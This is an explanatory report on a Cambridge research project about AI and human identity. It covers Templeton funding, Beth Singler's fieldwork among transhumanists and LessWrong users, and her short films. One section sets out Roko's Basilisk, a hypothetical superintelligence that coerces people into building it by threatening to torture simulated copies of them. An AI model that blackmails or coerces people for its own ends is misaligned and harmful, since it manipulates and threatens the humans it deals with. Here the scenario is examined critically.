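# Human Identity in an Age of Nearly-Human Machines: the Faraday Institute's research project on AI and robotics

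## What was the project, who paid for it and what did it set out to find?

Human Identity in an Age of Nearly-Human Machines was a research project on how robots and artificial intelligence affect people's idea of a human being. It ran between 2015 and 2018 at the Faraday Institute for Science and Religion in Cambridge, and the Templeton World Charity Foundation funded it. John Wyatt, a medical ethicist, and Peter Robinson, a computer scientist, led it. Beth Singler, an anthropologist who studies new religious movements, was its research associate. The project produced a series of short films, several papers by Singler on people who expect superintelligence (AI that far exceeds humans in almost every kind of thinking), and a book of essays by Christian scholars.

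### The institute and the Templeton money

The Faraday Institute does academic research on how science and religion relate, and it runs courses and lectures for the public. It opened in 2006 with a $2 million grant from the John Templeton Foundation. The investor John Templeton (1912–2008) set up that foundation and two other charities, the Templeton World Charity Foundation and the Templeton Religion Trust. The three are separate, though people often call them all "Templeton", and each has funded work at the institute. The Templeton Religion Trust gave the most recent of these grants, £649,929 for *Mapping the landscape of science-religion conflict (in the UK)*, which covered 2019 to 2022.

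The project on machines was funded from a much larger Templeton World Charity Foundation award, number TWCF0103. The foundation's grant entry, *The Science of Human Flourishing*, lists $5,813,304 for April 2015 to September 2018, under the direction of Robert White, a geophysicist who has also directed the Faraday Institute. According to Wyatt, Singler and Robinson in *Human identity in an age of machines*, the project's page on the website of Cambridge's Computer Laboratory, six sub-projects and a programme of public outreach shared the money. Other sub-projects dealt with mystical experience, how character forms in adversity, and purpose in biology. The foundation's entry has no breakdown by sub-project, so this project's share is unknown.

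The foundation described the programme's purpose as gaining "new scientific and spiritual information", in line with John Templeton's wishes as a donor. Few funders of science would describe their aims that way, and Templeton money had critics long before this grant. In *Thin end of generous wedge*, an opinion piece in the *Times Higher Education*, Sunny Bains argued that people who worry about drug companies paying for research should also worry about private foundations, because they too "have axes to grind". Bains's examples included a fellowship that sent science journalists to Cambridge to learn about science and religion, and research at Oxford on the biological effects of religion. By 2011 the unease was common enough for *Nature* to run a feature, Waldrop's *Faith in science* (2011), on why a foundation that calls itself a friend of science makes so many researchers uncomfortable.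 The biologist Jerry Coyne accused the Faraday Institute itself of proselytising children by promoting books about God, in a post on his blog, Why Evolution Is True, that appears alongside *Francis Collins nabs Templeton Prize* (2020).

Templeton's own writings show that the critics are partly right, because he valued science mainly for its religious and theological potential. But he promoted a variety of ideas about how science might benefit religion and did not use his money to defend a single one. Waldrop wrote four years before this project's grant began, and Coyne's complaint was about children's books, so neither is evidence that the foundation steered the project's findings about machines. The money more plausibly influenced the choice of questions. A secular research council might well have paid for a study of how people see robots, but it would probably not have put the image of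 God near the top of its list of questions. The foundation also funded work outside religious institutes. Singler's curriculum vitae lists a £300,000 grant from the same foundation and Google DeepMind, an AI company, for a study of stories about AI at a different Cambridge centre, starting in September 2018.

### The team and its dates

Wyatt came to the subject from medicine. He worked for more than 25 years as a paediatrician in a London neonatal intensive care unit, researched brain damage in newborn babies, and is now an emeritus professor at University College London. He writes in his Faraday Institute profile that this work made him aware of disputes about the nature of humanity at the beginning and end of life. Those disputes are largely about personhood, the status of being someone rather than something, and the moral claims that come with it. Personhood is also at issue when people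 ask what a very lifelike machine is owed.

Robinson covered the technology, particularly machines that respond to emotion, and lectured on their ethics during the project. Singler had just finished a doctorate on the Indigo Children, a New Age idea that describes certain children and adults in terms of evolution and spirituality. The biographies for a public event in London, Theos' *Robots, Humans and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), describe her thesis as the first in-depth ethnography of that movement. Ethnography is research by observing and taking part in a group's life, in person or online. Singler had also worked as a freelance script editor, which turned out to be useful.

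In *Pain in the Machine*, a late-2016 Faraday Institute interview, Singler said that Wyatt and Robinson both had "a faith background" and long-standing ties to the institute. The theologian Stephen Williams of Queen's University, Belfast, also took part in the project, according to his biography in SPCK's essay collection *The Robot Will See You Now*.

Accounts of the project give different dates, but they are easy to reconcile. Wyatt and Williams, who edited the book, date the project to 2015–18, which matches the grant. Singler, the research associate, held her post from February 2016 to October 2018, so she arrived ten months into the grant. In *Ch-ch-changes* (Singler 2016), her first blog post about the job, she writes as if the work were still about to start. Some of the results appeared after the grant ended. In August 2016, for example, Singler gave a conference paper on hope and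 distress among believers in an AI apocalypse, and her journal article on the theme came out in 2019.

### The hypothesis and the five questions

The team set out to test the hypothesis that, as technology advances, people deal with intelligent machines more often and more intensely, and that this is already changing how both the public and scholars understand human identity. They stated it in roughly these terms in their proposal, which the Cambridge Computer Laboratory published as *Human identity in an age of machines*.

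Wyatt and colleagues were more cautious on the project's page. They set out to find out whether the abilities and behaviour of humans and machines are really converging and, if so, whether this is likely to lead to fundamental changes in what people think it means to be human. This makes the second question depend on the first, but people could revise their idea of themselves without any real convergence, because of machines that only seem human or films about machines that nobody has built.

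Five research questions followed from the hypothesis. The first was what advances in robotics and AI imply for popular ideas of human nature, as expressed in films and novels. This question is the closest of the five to the hypothesis, but it is complicated by influence in the other direction, since a film can shape what engineers try to build. The organisers of the project's 2016 short course evidently knew this, because they asked there how fictional robots affect "contemporary attitudes and technological priorities".

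Next the team asked about religious teaching on human uniqueness, above all the Jewish and Christian teaching that human beings have a special standing because God made them in God's image. A machine that reasons poses a problem for this teaching if the image of God is a capacity such as reason, but nothing a machine can do challenges it if the image is a relationship that God has chosen to have with human beings.

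The third question has two parts. The first is whether a good simulation of human speech and behaviour gives any new insight into what human beings are. The second is whether such simulations "confirm and reinforce" a materialist view of human nature and personhood, on which a person is only a physical system. Confirming that view is different from reinforcing it, because a machine that talks like a person might be evidence that talking requires nothing beyond matter, or it might just make people more inclined to believe so. An anthropologist can observe that inclination, but judging the evidence is a job for philosophers.

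The fourth question was about simulated empathy. If people increasingly accept assistive robots as a source of companionship, love and meaning, what does that mean for the care of children, and of disabled and elderly people? This is a practical matter, since a care home could buy such a robot even if no one had settled what the robot is. The last question was which ethical and regulatory frameworks suit machines that interact with people, and whether the making of human-like robots should itself be controlled. Data on what people believe could not answer that question, because it is about what ought to happen.

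Wyatt and colleagues said they chose humanoid robots because the robots' appearance, movement and responsiveness were becoming "virtually indistinguishable from human beings", while AI systems were getting better at simulating compassion and emotional intelligence. The first claim overstated how humanlike robots were at the time. The ones that drew public sympathy in 2016 were Boston Dynamics prototypes, which people knew from videos of them being shoved and tripped. The second claim was more accurate, but simulating emotion doesn't require a body. Humanoid robots still make sense as the hard case, because people may wonder whether a machine is a person if it has a face and appears to feel sorry for them, whereas nobody wonders this about a pocket calculator, even though it beats every human at arithmetic.

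### The planned method

The team planned to use small group discussions and individual semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer has a list of topics but can depart from it to follow up on answers. They meant to approach people in computing, AI and robotics, philosophy, theology, neuroscience, neurology and the social sciences, along with political and regulatory authorities.

Interviewing experts is a sensible way to collect arguments but a poor way to test the hypothesis. An interviewer can find out whether a roboticist and a theologian mean the same thing by "empathy", and can question them further where they misunderstand each other. But to show that ideas of human identity are changing, researchers need to put the same questions to comparable people at two or more dates, or at least compare their results with an older survey. To show that machines are the cause, they also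 need to measure how much each person deals with machines, so they can compare heavy users with light ones. The proposal does neither, and it has no plan for sampling the general public, whose ideas make up half of the hypothesis. Experts can say whether they think attitudes have shifted, but their opinions don't measure the change.

The team may not have minded much. Their "fundamental aim" in the same proposal was to promote a conversation between people in different disciplines, which didn't require testing anything. Singler also described bringing experts together as a core element of the project.

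### The workshops, and the missing interviews

The largest gathering was a weekend course in Cambridge on 16–18 September 2016. Singler (2016) had advertised it in *Short Course* as a conversation between disciplines. It was open to the public, and a full-price residential place cost £290, while a non-residential student place cost £90. The Faraday Institute's programme lists nine speakers and three sessions of small group discussion. Wyatt opened with a talk on robots and human identity, and the astronomer Martin Rees spoke on AI and the search for extraterrestrial life. Michael Burdett addressed the question of personhood by asking whether we can say "you" to an artefact.

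Singler (2016) reported in *Reality, Robots and Religion* that computer scientists and Christian theologians there both dismissed the idea of AI as a person or a genuine intelligence as a "category mistake". The phrase comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, whose standard example is a visitor who has seen all the colleges and libraries of Oxford and then asks where the university is, as if it were one more building. On this view, asking whether a computer might be a person is the same sort of mistake. This bears on the scholarly half of the hypothesis, because it suggests that these scholars, at least, were not revising their idea of human identity under pressure from machines. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one weekend and from the people who happened to raise the matter with Singler.

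Singler was not convinced by the agreement. She argued that people treat things as persons whether or not philosophers think they should, and that they can judge even each other only by appearances. One speaker suggested that old friends might have been acting all along. Singler noted that if the speaker died without finding out, it would have made no difference. She also saw something religious in the continuing belief that AI will become a genuine person. She observed that the only religious response presented that weekend was Christian, although "Christian and other religious understandings" had been promised in the proposal.

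The same course included a theological workshop. Singler said in the late-2016 interview that publications might result from it, but the team seems to have published neither a list of attendees nor a report of the discussion. Singler also recorded a roundtable that September with four other participants. *Artificial Intelligence and Religion* (Singler and Cotter, 2020) names them as Christopher Cotter, Vivian Asimos, Jonathan Tuckett and a Dr Morelli. The Religious Studies Project, a podcast, released the recording in February 2017 and billed it as an "initial conversation". Singler also organised workshops with leaders of several faiths at Windsor Castle between 2017 and 2019, but these were for a separate project at another Cambridge centre.

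No report of the semi-structured interviews can be found. They do not appear in the Faraday Institute's *The Science of Human Flourishing* (2020), the final summary of the whole grant, or among the duties in Singler's CV. Singler lists interviews with theologians and philosophers, but those were for the films. Perhaps the team held the semi-structured interviews and never wrote them up, or perhaps the plan changed after an ethnographer joined.

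The project's ethnography included a day in June 2016 at a conference on the future of machine intelligence at Jesus College, Cambridge, attended by AI researchers, financiers and entrepreneurs. The conference followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it, so nobody can check Singler's account against named speakers. One discussion was about placing things on two scales, consciousness and "humanlikeness", with a brick near the bottom and the robot heroine of the film *Ex Machina* much higher up. Most of the room laughed when somebody pointed out that no one worries about the torture of iPhones.

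Singler objected, on the spot and at more length on her blog, that humanlikeness is not an objective quality of the machine. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, should score barely above the brick, yet fans drew it as an anime boy or girl after its victories. When Boston Dynamics' robots fell over, people online shouted "Bully!" at the humans. This is a good objection to the scales but weaker support for the project's hypothesis, because people have long read human intentions into animals and natural phenomena, as Singler granted. The fans' drawings also show only how they see AlphaGo, and don't yet show anything about how they see themselves.

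## What did Beth Singler's fieldwork find among people who expect superintelligent AI?

Singler studied two groups where people expect superintelligence: a transhumanist society that met in Britain, and LessWrong, an online forum about rational thinking. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, suffering and death. Most people in such groups are not religious, but Singler found that they talk about the future of AI much as Christians have talked about the end of the world, since some look forward to a perfected life and others fear that AI will judge them.

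### Roko's Basilisk

Singler described her paper on Roko's Basilisk as the first research to come out of the project. She presented it at a conference in 2016 and published it in a journal as *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2017). The basilisk is a thought experiment that a user called Roko posted on LessWrong in July 2010. It is named after a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because just hearing the argument would supposedly put someone in danger.

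Roko began with a superintelligence that is on humanity's side and would want people to create it as soon as possible. People in the past could have sped up its creation with donations, and they would have given more if they had expected punishment for holding back. So the AI might have a reason to punish everyone who knew about the risks to humanity's survival and didn't give all their disposable income to reducing them. Roko admitted that this would be unjust. In Singler's account of the argument, the AI could punish even people who had died, by making simulated copies of them and tormenting the copies forever.

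Nobody in the future can threaten people in the past. Roko tried to get round this problem with timeless decision theory, a theory of rational choice by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded LessWrong. *Roko's basilisk*, an article on the forum's wiki, explains the theory with a two-player game. If both players cooperate they get $10 each, and if both defect they get $1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other player gets nothing. Defecting pays better whatever the other player does, so standard causal decision theory recommends it, even against an exact copy of oneself. But exact copies always make the same choice, so they would each get $10 if they cooperated. Timeless decision theory takes this correlation into account and recommends that they cooperate.

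The players don't have to be alive at the same time. Suppose Alice can predict exactly what Bob will do, although he doesn't exist yet. If she foresees that he will punish her for not leaving him money, she has a reason to leave it, and Bob has a reason to be someone who punishes. In Roko's argument, the AI is Bob and Alice is any reader who has thought about the AI carefully enough to predict it, so people who have never thought about it are safe.

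Most of the users who commented rejected this. Once the AI exists, torturing people for their past decisions uses up resources and changes nothing. Humans also can't predict a superintelligence in enough detail, so the AI could let them believe the threat and never carry it out. There is also little point in blackmailing someone who is known never to give in.

Yudkowsky nevertheless deleted the post and banned the topic for more than five years. In an angry comment at the time, he wrote that he wanted to spare people "horrible nightmares" and avoid giving distant superintelligences a motive for blackmail. In 2014 he explained on Reddit that he had never thought Roko was right. He had feared that some unknown variant of the idea might work, and he saw no reason to leave the post up when readers had nothing to gain from it. He also called his outburst foolish. The two accounts are compatible,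 though he sounded much calmer about the danger in 2014. The ban drew attention to the basilisk, and because users couldn't discuss it on LessWrong, outsiders assumed that they believed in it.

### Pascal's wager and implicit religion

Singler's title compares the basilisk with an argument by Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician. Pascal thought that reason can't settle whether God exists, but that everyone has to live as if he does or as if he doesn't. A believer gives up something finite, *c*, such as some pleasures. If God exists, which has probability *p*, the believer gains an infinite reward. The expected gain from believing is therefore *p* × ∞ − *c*, which is infinite for any *p* above zero, so it makes sense to believe even if God is very unlikely to exist. *Redux*, a post on the science blog The Last Word on Nothing, gives the version closest to the basilisk,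 in which unbelievers also go to hell.

Under both arguments, people should change their lives because of a powerful being that they can't observe. If the AI's punishment is eternal, even a small probability of such a being outweighs everything else in both arguments. Both also have the same weakness, which is that a rival God might punish Pascal's believers and a rival AI might punish Roko's donors.

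But God's existence doesn't depend on whether people bet on it, whereas the AI can't hurt anyone if nobody builds it. Ignorance protects people from the basilisk, so a believer, unlike a missionary, ought to keep quiet about it. Pascal wanted converts, while Roko concluded that people should *not* build an AI with these values, because it might torture those who had failed to help it. Singler's account leaves out Roko's conclusion. In 2019 she wrote that LessWrong's users could respond by helping to create the being that threatened them. The threat would have pushed people to do this if it worked, but Roko offered it as an objection to the design.

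Singler classifies expectations about superintelligent AI as implicit religion, a term in religious studies for secular commitments that work in some ways like a religion. In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* she stresses that this contrasts with how these communities see themselves, since they aim to perfect human reason and treat religion as its opposite. Some LessWrong users noticed the parallel themselves and joked that they had first heard of the basilisk in Sunday school.

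### How many readers were frightened?

Yudkowsky wrote in 2010 that the post had caused "actual psychological damage" to some readers, and Singler relied on this as evidence of despair. There is a little more evidence of the same kind. Roko reported that one person at Yudkowsky's research institute had suffered terrible nightmares. Someone started an article about the basilisk on RationalWiki, a site often critical of LessWrong, after getting emails from readers who were obsessing over the idea even though they knew it was silly.

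Singler could have found better evidence in LessWrong's 2016 survey, which she used for figures on the site's membership and which also had a long set of questions about the basilisk. Of the 1,469 people who answered one of them, 75 (5%) thought that Roko's argument was correct. Another 339 (23%) thought it correct but rejected its conclusions for other reasons. About a fifth of respondents had felt some anxiety about the basilisk, though more than half of these added that they worry about everything. Asked the longest they had spent worrying, 93 of 1,518 people chose a day or more, including eight who chose more than a month.

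So the basilisk frightened some people, a few of them badly, but most readers didn't believe it or worry for long. The survey is better evidence than an angry moderator's remark, but it has weaknesses. It took place six years after the post, people could easily give joke answers, and anyone the basilisk had driven off the forum may never have seen the questions.

Singler reports an accusation that the basilisk was a way of raising money for Yudkowsky's institute. In the survey, people who thought the argument was correct were about twice as likely as others to have donated, but they gave only about 5% of the money, roughly their share of the respondents.

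### Hope at a conference and despair on a forum

In a 2019 article for a journal of religion and science, Singler discussed the basilisk alongside a much more cheerful case. She had presented the material at a conference in Bedford in April 2018. The article introduced a method she calls an anthropology of anxiety, in which the researcher records what people fear, describes the form the fear takes and looks for its cultural sources, including science fiction.

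The hopeful case was a two-day conference that a philosophical society held at a British university. Singler does not name the society or the place, but she mentions that AlphaGo was playing the Go champion Lee Sedol at the time, which dates the event to March 2016, soon after she joined the project. The society's Facebook group had 681 members, and about 60 of them came. Men outnumbered women by roughly four to one, and most attendees were young white undergraduates in philosophy or the sciences. Singler took part in the discussions and joined a group for newcomers.

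One speaker, whom she calls E, led a transhumanist organisation and argued for "phasing out suffering". E said that natural selection had left people discontented and greedy, and that technology could reset their moods so that they were happier from birth. The audience raised *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society that keeps its lower classes content with a drug. E replied that Huxley had described a stagnant society, whereas happier people would be more active and harder to dominate. The discussion moved on to people who might live for ever, leave the Earth and no longer be recognisably human.

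Singler calls this "existential hope", the belief that technology can make human minds and bodies more rational and happier, and that this is progress even if it changes what a human being is. She compares it with the early Christian hope for a perfect new world in which God raises the righteous in glorified bodies. The parallel is good, since both are hopes for a better body and an end to suffering and death. Singler also argues that anxiety lies behind the hope, because the speakers were so unhappy with the world as it is. This is less persuasive, because by that standard every wish for improvement, such as wanting a cure for malaria, would be a sign of anxiety.

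Singler suggested to the newcomers' group that their search for the ultimate ground of "the good" sounded like talk about God, and they strongly denied the parallel. They had a fair case on this point, because many philosophers have looked for a single basis for ethics without believing in God. Singler still thinks that transhumanists draw on religious language, "perhaps unconsciously". That may be true, but the claim needs other evidence, because nobody can refute a claim about unconscious borrowing by denying it.

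In a survey of LessWrong users, 84.2% of those who answered the question held no religious views, but only 29.9% came from families without any religion. Many users had therefore grown up around religious ideas and could have carried some of them into their thinking about AI. The respondents' average age was 28, and about five times as many reported their sex at birth as male as female.

Singler mostly read LessWrong without posting, and her main example there, the basilisk, was already six years old when she began, so she was reading a record of the panic. She calls what she found "existential despair", meaning fear for the future of humanity or of oneself. She saw a simpler form of it, without LessWrong's long philosophical arguments, on Twitter in October 2018, when Boston Dynamics released a video of its robot Atlas leaping over obstacles. People posted short expressions of fear, often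 with memes or references to Skynet, the AI that tries to destroy humanity in the *Terminator* films.

To explain the fear, Singler adapted an idea from the anthropologist Mary Douglas, who described dirt as "matter out of place". Shoes aren't dirty in themselves, only when they're on a dining table. Singler proposes that AI makes people anxious because it is "mind out of place", a mind where they don't expect to find one. The basilisk is an extreme case, since it seems to act on people before it exists.

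This may well explain why a leaping robot is unsettling, but it can't fully explain how people react to AI. AlphaGo's victory frightened people on Twitter and pleased a speaker at the conference, who had won a bet on it, though they were all reacting to the same mind in the same unexpected place. And the basilisk tortures people, so it would be frightening even if its mind were where people expected one.

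Two cases can show that such hopes and fears exist, but not how common they are. Singler chose these two because they illustrated her theme, and both groups consist mostly of young men. The conference is relevant to the project's hypothesis because people there were ready to let humanity become something else. But they had chosen to attend a transhumanist event, so they may well have held this view already, and Singler has no evidence that they got it from dealing with machines.

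### Does it matter if a belief resembles religion?

Singler claims that beliefs about superintelligence resemble religious ones and partly derive from them. She does not claim that this makes them false. When she announced her paper on the basilisk, she said she would not debate whether the argument was valid.

Resemblances to religion are easy to find, perhaps too easy. Scott Alexander's *Is Everything A Religion?* (2015), a blog post popular among rationalists (the name LessWrong's users and their allies go by), shows this by describing medicine as a religion, with priests in white robes and taboos such as smoking. It even describes looking both ways before crossing the road as a ritual for avoiding buses. Alexander grants that some movements, such as environmentalism, seem more religious than others, and attributes this to their being communities with shared values, rules and heroes. He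 objects mainly to the word "religion", because it suggests blind faith. Singler doesn't use the word that way, but she relies on some rather easy parallels. For example, she compares effective altruists' pledge to give at least a tenth of their income to the most effective causes with a religious tithe, though a tenth is also just a convenient fraction.

The historian Thomas Moynihan, in *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, accepts that Christian ideas have shaped these debates but still considers the risks from AI "very real". He compares the worry about an AI that doesn't share human values with medieval worries about what an all-powerful God might do if nothing restrained him. But he distinguishes apocalypse, which completes the moral order, from extinction, after which the universe carries on with nobody left to care about right and wrong.

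The basilisk is an apocalyptic idea because the AI in it would judge and punish people. Yudkowsky mainly warns of extinction, arguing that if anyone builds a superintelligent AI, everyone will die. Singler therefore chose one of the most religious-looking ideas on LessWrong, and most of the site's users reject it. The basilisk is a poor guide to the fear of extinction, which involves no judgment and no saved minority.

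It is more useful to examine the arguments about AI directly than to cite centuries of failed predictions of the end of the world, as a sceptic might. Jesus's failure to return on a predicted date isn't evidence about what a machine can do. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a contributor to the page *The AI Messiah* answers the sceptic differently, saying that people who work on AI risk reason better than most millenarians because they think for longer and invite criticism. This would matter if it were true, but members of most movements think well of their own reasoning.

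Others have since used the comparison with religion as an accusation. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) reports that the investor Marc Andreessen blamed "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" after an attack in April 2026 on the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The philosopher Émile Torres uses the term "secular religion" for transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and several related movements, and thinks trying to realise their vision would end in human extinction.

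Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer, objects that this treats people as allies when they disagree about something important. Andreessen expects AI to change the world roughly as the internet did, while many people who work on AI safety think it could kill everyone or make everyone immortal. Brennan concedes that the camps are somewhat alike, and compares them to Lutherans, who most hate "a different kind of Lutheran". Singler's article partly avoids this problem because it distinguishes the hopeful from the fearful, though it traces both outlooks to anxiety.

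### "Blessed by the algorithm"

After the project ended, Singler turned from committed believers in superintelligence to ordinary Twitter users. For *Blessed by the algorithm* (Singler, 2020), she searched for that phrase and found 181 tweets from September 2014 to October 2019. She sorted them by hand into seven types, and some tweets fitted more than one.

| Type of tweet | Number |
|---|---|
| Success or failure of something the user had posted | 31 |
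| Quality of recommendations, such as songs on Spotify | 19 |
| Success or failure in a gig-economy job | 33 |
| General statements about being blessed | 54 |
| Specifically religious elements, such as prayer | 15 |
| Negative tweets | 7 |
| References to science fiction | 3 |
| More than one type | 19 |

The phrase spread most in March 2018, after Keith Coleman, a vice-president at Twitter, quoted a driver for the taxi app Lyft: "Today has been great. I've been blessed by the algorithm." Lyft's software assigns jobs to drivers without giving reasons. "Blessed" is a natural word for good luck from a power one can't see or control, and a driver can use it without believing the software has a mind. Singler found only seven tweets from people who said they had been "cursed" by the algorithm.

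She argues that such language counts against the theory that technological progress makes societies secular. The tweets are weak evidence for this. A search for "blessed" is bound to turn up religious vocabulary, and even counting the mixed tweets, only 26 of the 181 had any other specifically religious element. People also use words with religious origins without meaning anything religious, as with "goodbye", which began as "God be with you".

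Singler accepts that many of the tweets were jokes or metaphors, but thinks that jokes can help new religions gain acceptance. She discusses the Turing Church, a transhumanist movement whose leading figure, Giulio Prisco, hopes that people will find gods among the stars, build gods and become gods. She doesn't show that joking on Twitter helped the movement grow. Her example does show that a transhumanist leader can welcome the comparison with religion, which the newcomers' group rejected.

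Singler has continued this work at the University of Zurich. In 2024 she published a textbook, *Religion and Artificial Intelligence*, and edited *The Cambridge Companion to Religion and Artificial Intelligence* with Fraser Watts, a psychologist and theologian. Both came out after ChatGPT had made it possible for anyone to ask a language model a religious question, which hardly anyone could do during the project.

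## What did the films and public work do, and whom did they reach?

During her fieldwork, Singler made four short documentaries about AI, on whether machines could feel pain, be friends, behave ethically or be conscious. The first won a national award and had about 17,000 views on YouTube within a year. Singler showed it at festivals and in schools. She also described the series to a House of Lords committee, though the committee gave it less weight than her CV suggests.

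### *Pain in the Machine*

Cambridge Shorts, a University of Cambridge scheme, helped early-career researchers make films with local filmmakers. It was funded by the Wellcome Trust, a charity that funds medical research. Each film needed one researcher from the biomedical sciences and one from the arts, humanities or social sciences. Singler met her collaborator, the pharmacologist Ewan St John Smith, at what the University of Cambridge called "a kind of speed dating event". Smith ran a research group on pain and Singler was studying robots. She explained in *Writing the Script for AI* (Singler 2016) that they chose to ask whether robots could, and should, feel pain partly because of the rule about disciplines. The scheme gave them £4,000, and they made the film with Colin Ramsay and James Uren of Little Dragon Films.

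The 12-minute film came out on 31 October 2016. It opens with a woman who gets annoyed with her robot vacuum cleaner and kicks it down the stairs. Experts then discuss how pain works in humans, whether a machine could have anything like it, and whether anyone should build such a machine. *Pain in the Machine on YouTube* (Singler, 2016) lists their fields as AI and robotics, pain research, philosophy, anthropology, computer science and cognitive science. The film also includes clips from science fiction.

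The discussion starts with how pain protects people. The spinal cord can start pulling a finger away from a flame before the brain registers any pain, so the protective response doesn't require a feeling, although the University of Cambridge's summary of the film says the brain triggers the movement. Some machines already have a simple version of this response, such as lift doors that won't shut on people's fingers, but they lack the emotional side of pain. The neuroscientist Ben Seymour says in the film that some people consider pain "the pinnacle of consciousness", a remark that reached more people through Motherboard's *Why Robots Need to Feel Pain*.

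A robot that avoids damage is therefore much easier to justify than one that suffers. Some experts in the film thought emotion was intrinsic to pain, which might mean that nobody could build the useful part of pain without the unpleasant part. They may be right about human pain, but a robot could do without pain, since a sensor that stops a motor would protect it just as well.

The university's summary ends with the claim that emotionally literate robots "will, surely, have rights of their own". This doesn't follow, because a robot could recognise and display emotions without having any. Singler was more careful. She told the Faraday Institute that people might never be able to prove whether a machine feels what they feel, but would infer pain anyway, especially if the machine said it was in pain. She worried less about people wrongly inferring pain than about people still treating machines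 as objects once the machines are as intelligent as humans. She compared this with the mistreatment of animals and with Western societies' treatment of cultures they presumed to be less intelligent. But intelligence seems to be the wrong test. Hurting a mouse is wrong because the mouse suffers, regardless of its intelligence, and a highly intelligent machine might feel nothing.

In November 2017 the film won Best Research Film of the Year from the Arts and Humanities Research Council, a public body that funds university research, along with £2,000 towards another film. According to Singler (2017), there were hundreds of entries, and the judges looked for creative storytelling that captured the importance of arts and humanities research. The judges included a Channel 4 executive and a *Times Higher Education* journalist. The award is good evidence that the film was well made, but the judges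 weren't assessing whether its experts were right about pain.

By the time the council announced its shortlist, the film had 17,000 views on the university's YouTube channel. More than a third of these came in the first ten days, and about 70% before the end of 2016. The figures all come from Singler, and views don't show how many people watched to the end. Still, far more people probably saw the film than read her journal articles.

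### Friends, ethics and consciousness

*Pain in the Machine* was received well enough that the Faraday Institute funded three more films, which Singler made with the same filmmakers. The institute's website lists four funders for the series, without amounts: the institute itself, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI, a Cambridge research centre on AI), the Economic and Social Research Council, and the chip designer Arm. Since the Wellcome money had paid for the first film, these four probably paid mainly for the others.

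*Friend in the Machine* (Singler 2017) is a film about companion robots. Singler asked whether a robot can be a true friend, and whether people are lonely enough to want relationships with machines. Cambridge audiences could see the film at two festivals in October 2017, and the institute dates its online version 21 November. The description reproduced in Kidibot's *Friend In The Machine* mentions robots that keep people company, help autistic children communicate and assist an ageing population. These uses raise different problems, because a robot that sits with an elderly person may give the family an excuse to visit less, while one that helps a child talk to other people isn't replacing anyone.

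The interviewees came from universities and industry, and included Jem Davies, who ran Arm's machine-learning business. Arm had helped pay for the film and might profit if companion robots sold well. That interest doesn't make Davies wrong, but it is more direct than any the project had through its Templeton funding.

The filmmakers screened *Good in the Machine* (Singler 2018) on 18 July 2018, and the institute dates its online release to 23 July. The panel at the screening consisted of Stephen Cave, the director of CFI; Charlotte Stix, who worked there on AI policy; and Christopher Markou, a specialist in AI and law. The film covers both how to make a machine that behaves ethically and how people can use AI ethically. Either is possible without the other, since a criminal might misuse a well-behaved machine, and a hospital with the best intentions might install a badly designed one.

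Cambridge Network's *Little Dragon Films proudly presents third documentary film about AI* describes the task as giving machines "our shared human values". This assumes people share enough values for the task to make sense, though they disagree about many moral questions, including some this project addressed. The film was also used in schools. An Australian site, australiascience.tv's *Good in the Machine*, offers a teachers' resource for it and classifies it under topics such as ecosystems, the body and energy, so the science curriculum evidently had no obvious place for machine ethics.

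The last film, *Ghost in the Machine* (Singler 2019), is about whether an AI could ever be conscious, whether anyone could prove that it was, and what this would mean for society. The question of proof is the hardest, because people normally judge that others are conscious from their behaviour and from their similar bodies and brains. With a machine they would have only the behaviour, which its makers might have designed to look conscious. The institute dates the film 28 March 2019, about six months after the grant ended, and the filmmakers also showed it at that year's Cambridge Science Festival.

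Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher, was one of the experts in *Ghost in the Machine*. After the project ended, he and Singler wrote a paper together, *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024).

The published descriptions of the four films hardly mention religion. Singler's CV mentions interviews with theologians, but neither of her 2016 accounts of the experts in *Pain in the Machine* includes a theologian. This is relevant to the worry that Templeton money shaped the project. A viewer who found the films on the university's YouTube channel would have had little reason to think that an institute for science and religion was behind them.

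### Festivals, schools and surveys

Singler spoke about the films to many audiences. In March 2017 she addressed a Foreign Office workshop in Berlin about the stories people tell about AI. That May she gave a talk on robot pain at the Hay Festival, a literary festival in Wales that had chosen her as one of 30 thinkers to watch. The same month she took part in a debate at Churchill College, Cambridge, on whether AI and robotics will make people happier. Her CV also lists events at London's Science Museum and with the BBC technology programme *Click* in 2017, and at the Edinburgh and Cheltenham science festivals in 2018. She also visited schools and talked to staff at Amazon and Google DeepMind.

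Before the Hay Festival, Singler told the University of Cambridge that science fiction often gives people their first idea of a technology, but that it needs conflict and so tends to offer either utopia or dystopia. She also described "robomorphism", treating humans as if they were machines. Her example was Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, which aims to connect brains to computers so that people can keep up with AI. Robomorphism is closer to the project's main question than robot pain is, because it concerns how people see themselves. Singler also said that if people define themselves by their work and AI takes over mental jobs they enjoy, they will need another way to think about what humans are for.

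At least the first two films came with an online survey. With the one for *Pain in the Machine*, Singler wanted to learn who was watching, whether they had learned anything and what they thought the film had left out. The survey was a sensible way to get feedback but a poor measure of public opinion, because only viewers interested enough to click the link could answer. Like the project's planned interviews, it also couldn't show whether anyone's views had changed.

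### What did the House of Lords take from Singler?

The House of Lords set up a select committee on AI in 2017 and published its report, *AI in the UK*, on 16 April 2018. According to Singler's CV, she gave evidence to the committee, which then cited her research and films.

On 16 November 2017 six members of the committee visited Microsoft, two start-ups and CFI in Cambridge. At CFI, Singler was one of three people who spoke about stories and AI. The others were Sarah Dillon, who argued that fiction matters to policy, and Kanta Dihal, who discussed Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The committee's note of the visit, in an appendix to *AI in the UK*, has two sentences on Singler. The committee wrote that her team had made a series of short films "to provoke debate about AI and its implications", and that surveys released with each film had produced quantitative data on public opinion. The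 note includes none of that data and no findings from her fieldwork, and her name isn't in the report's list of witnesses.

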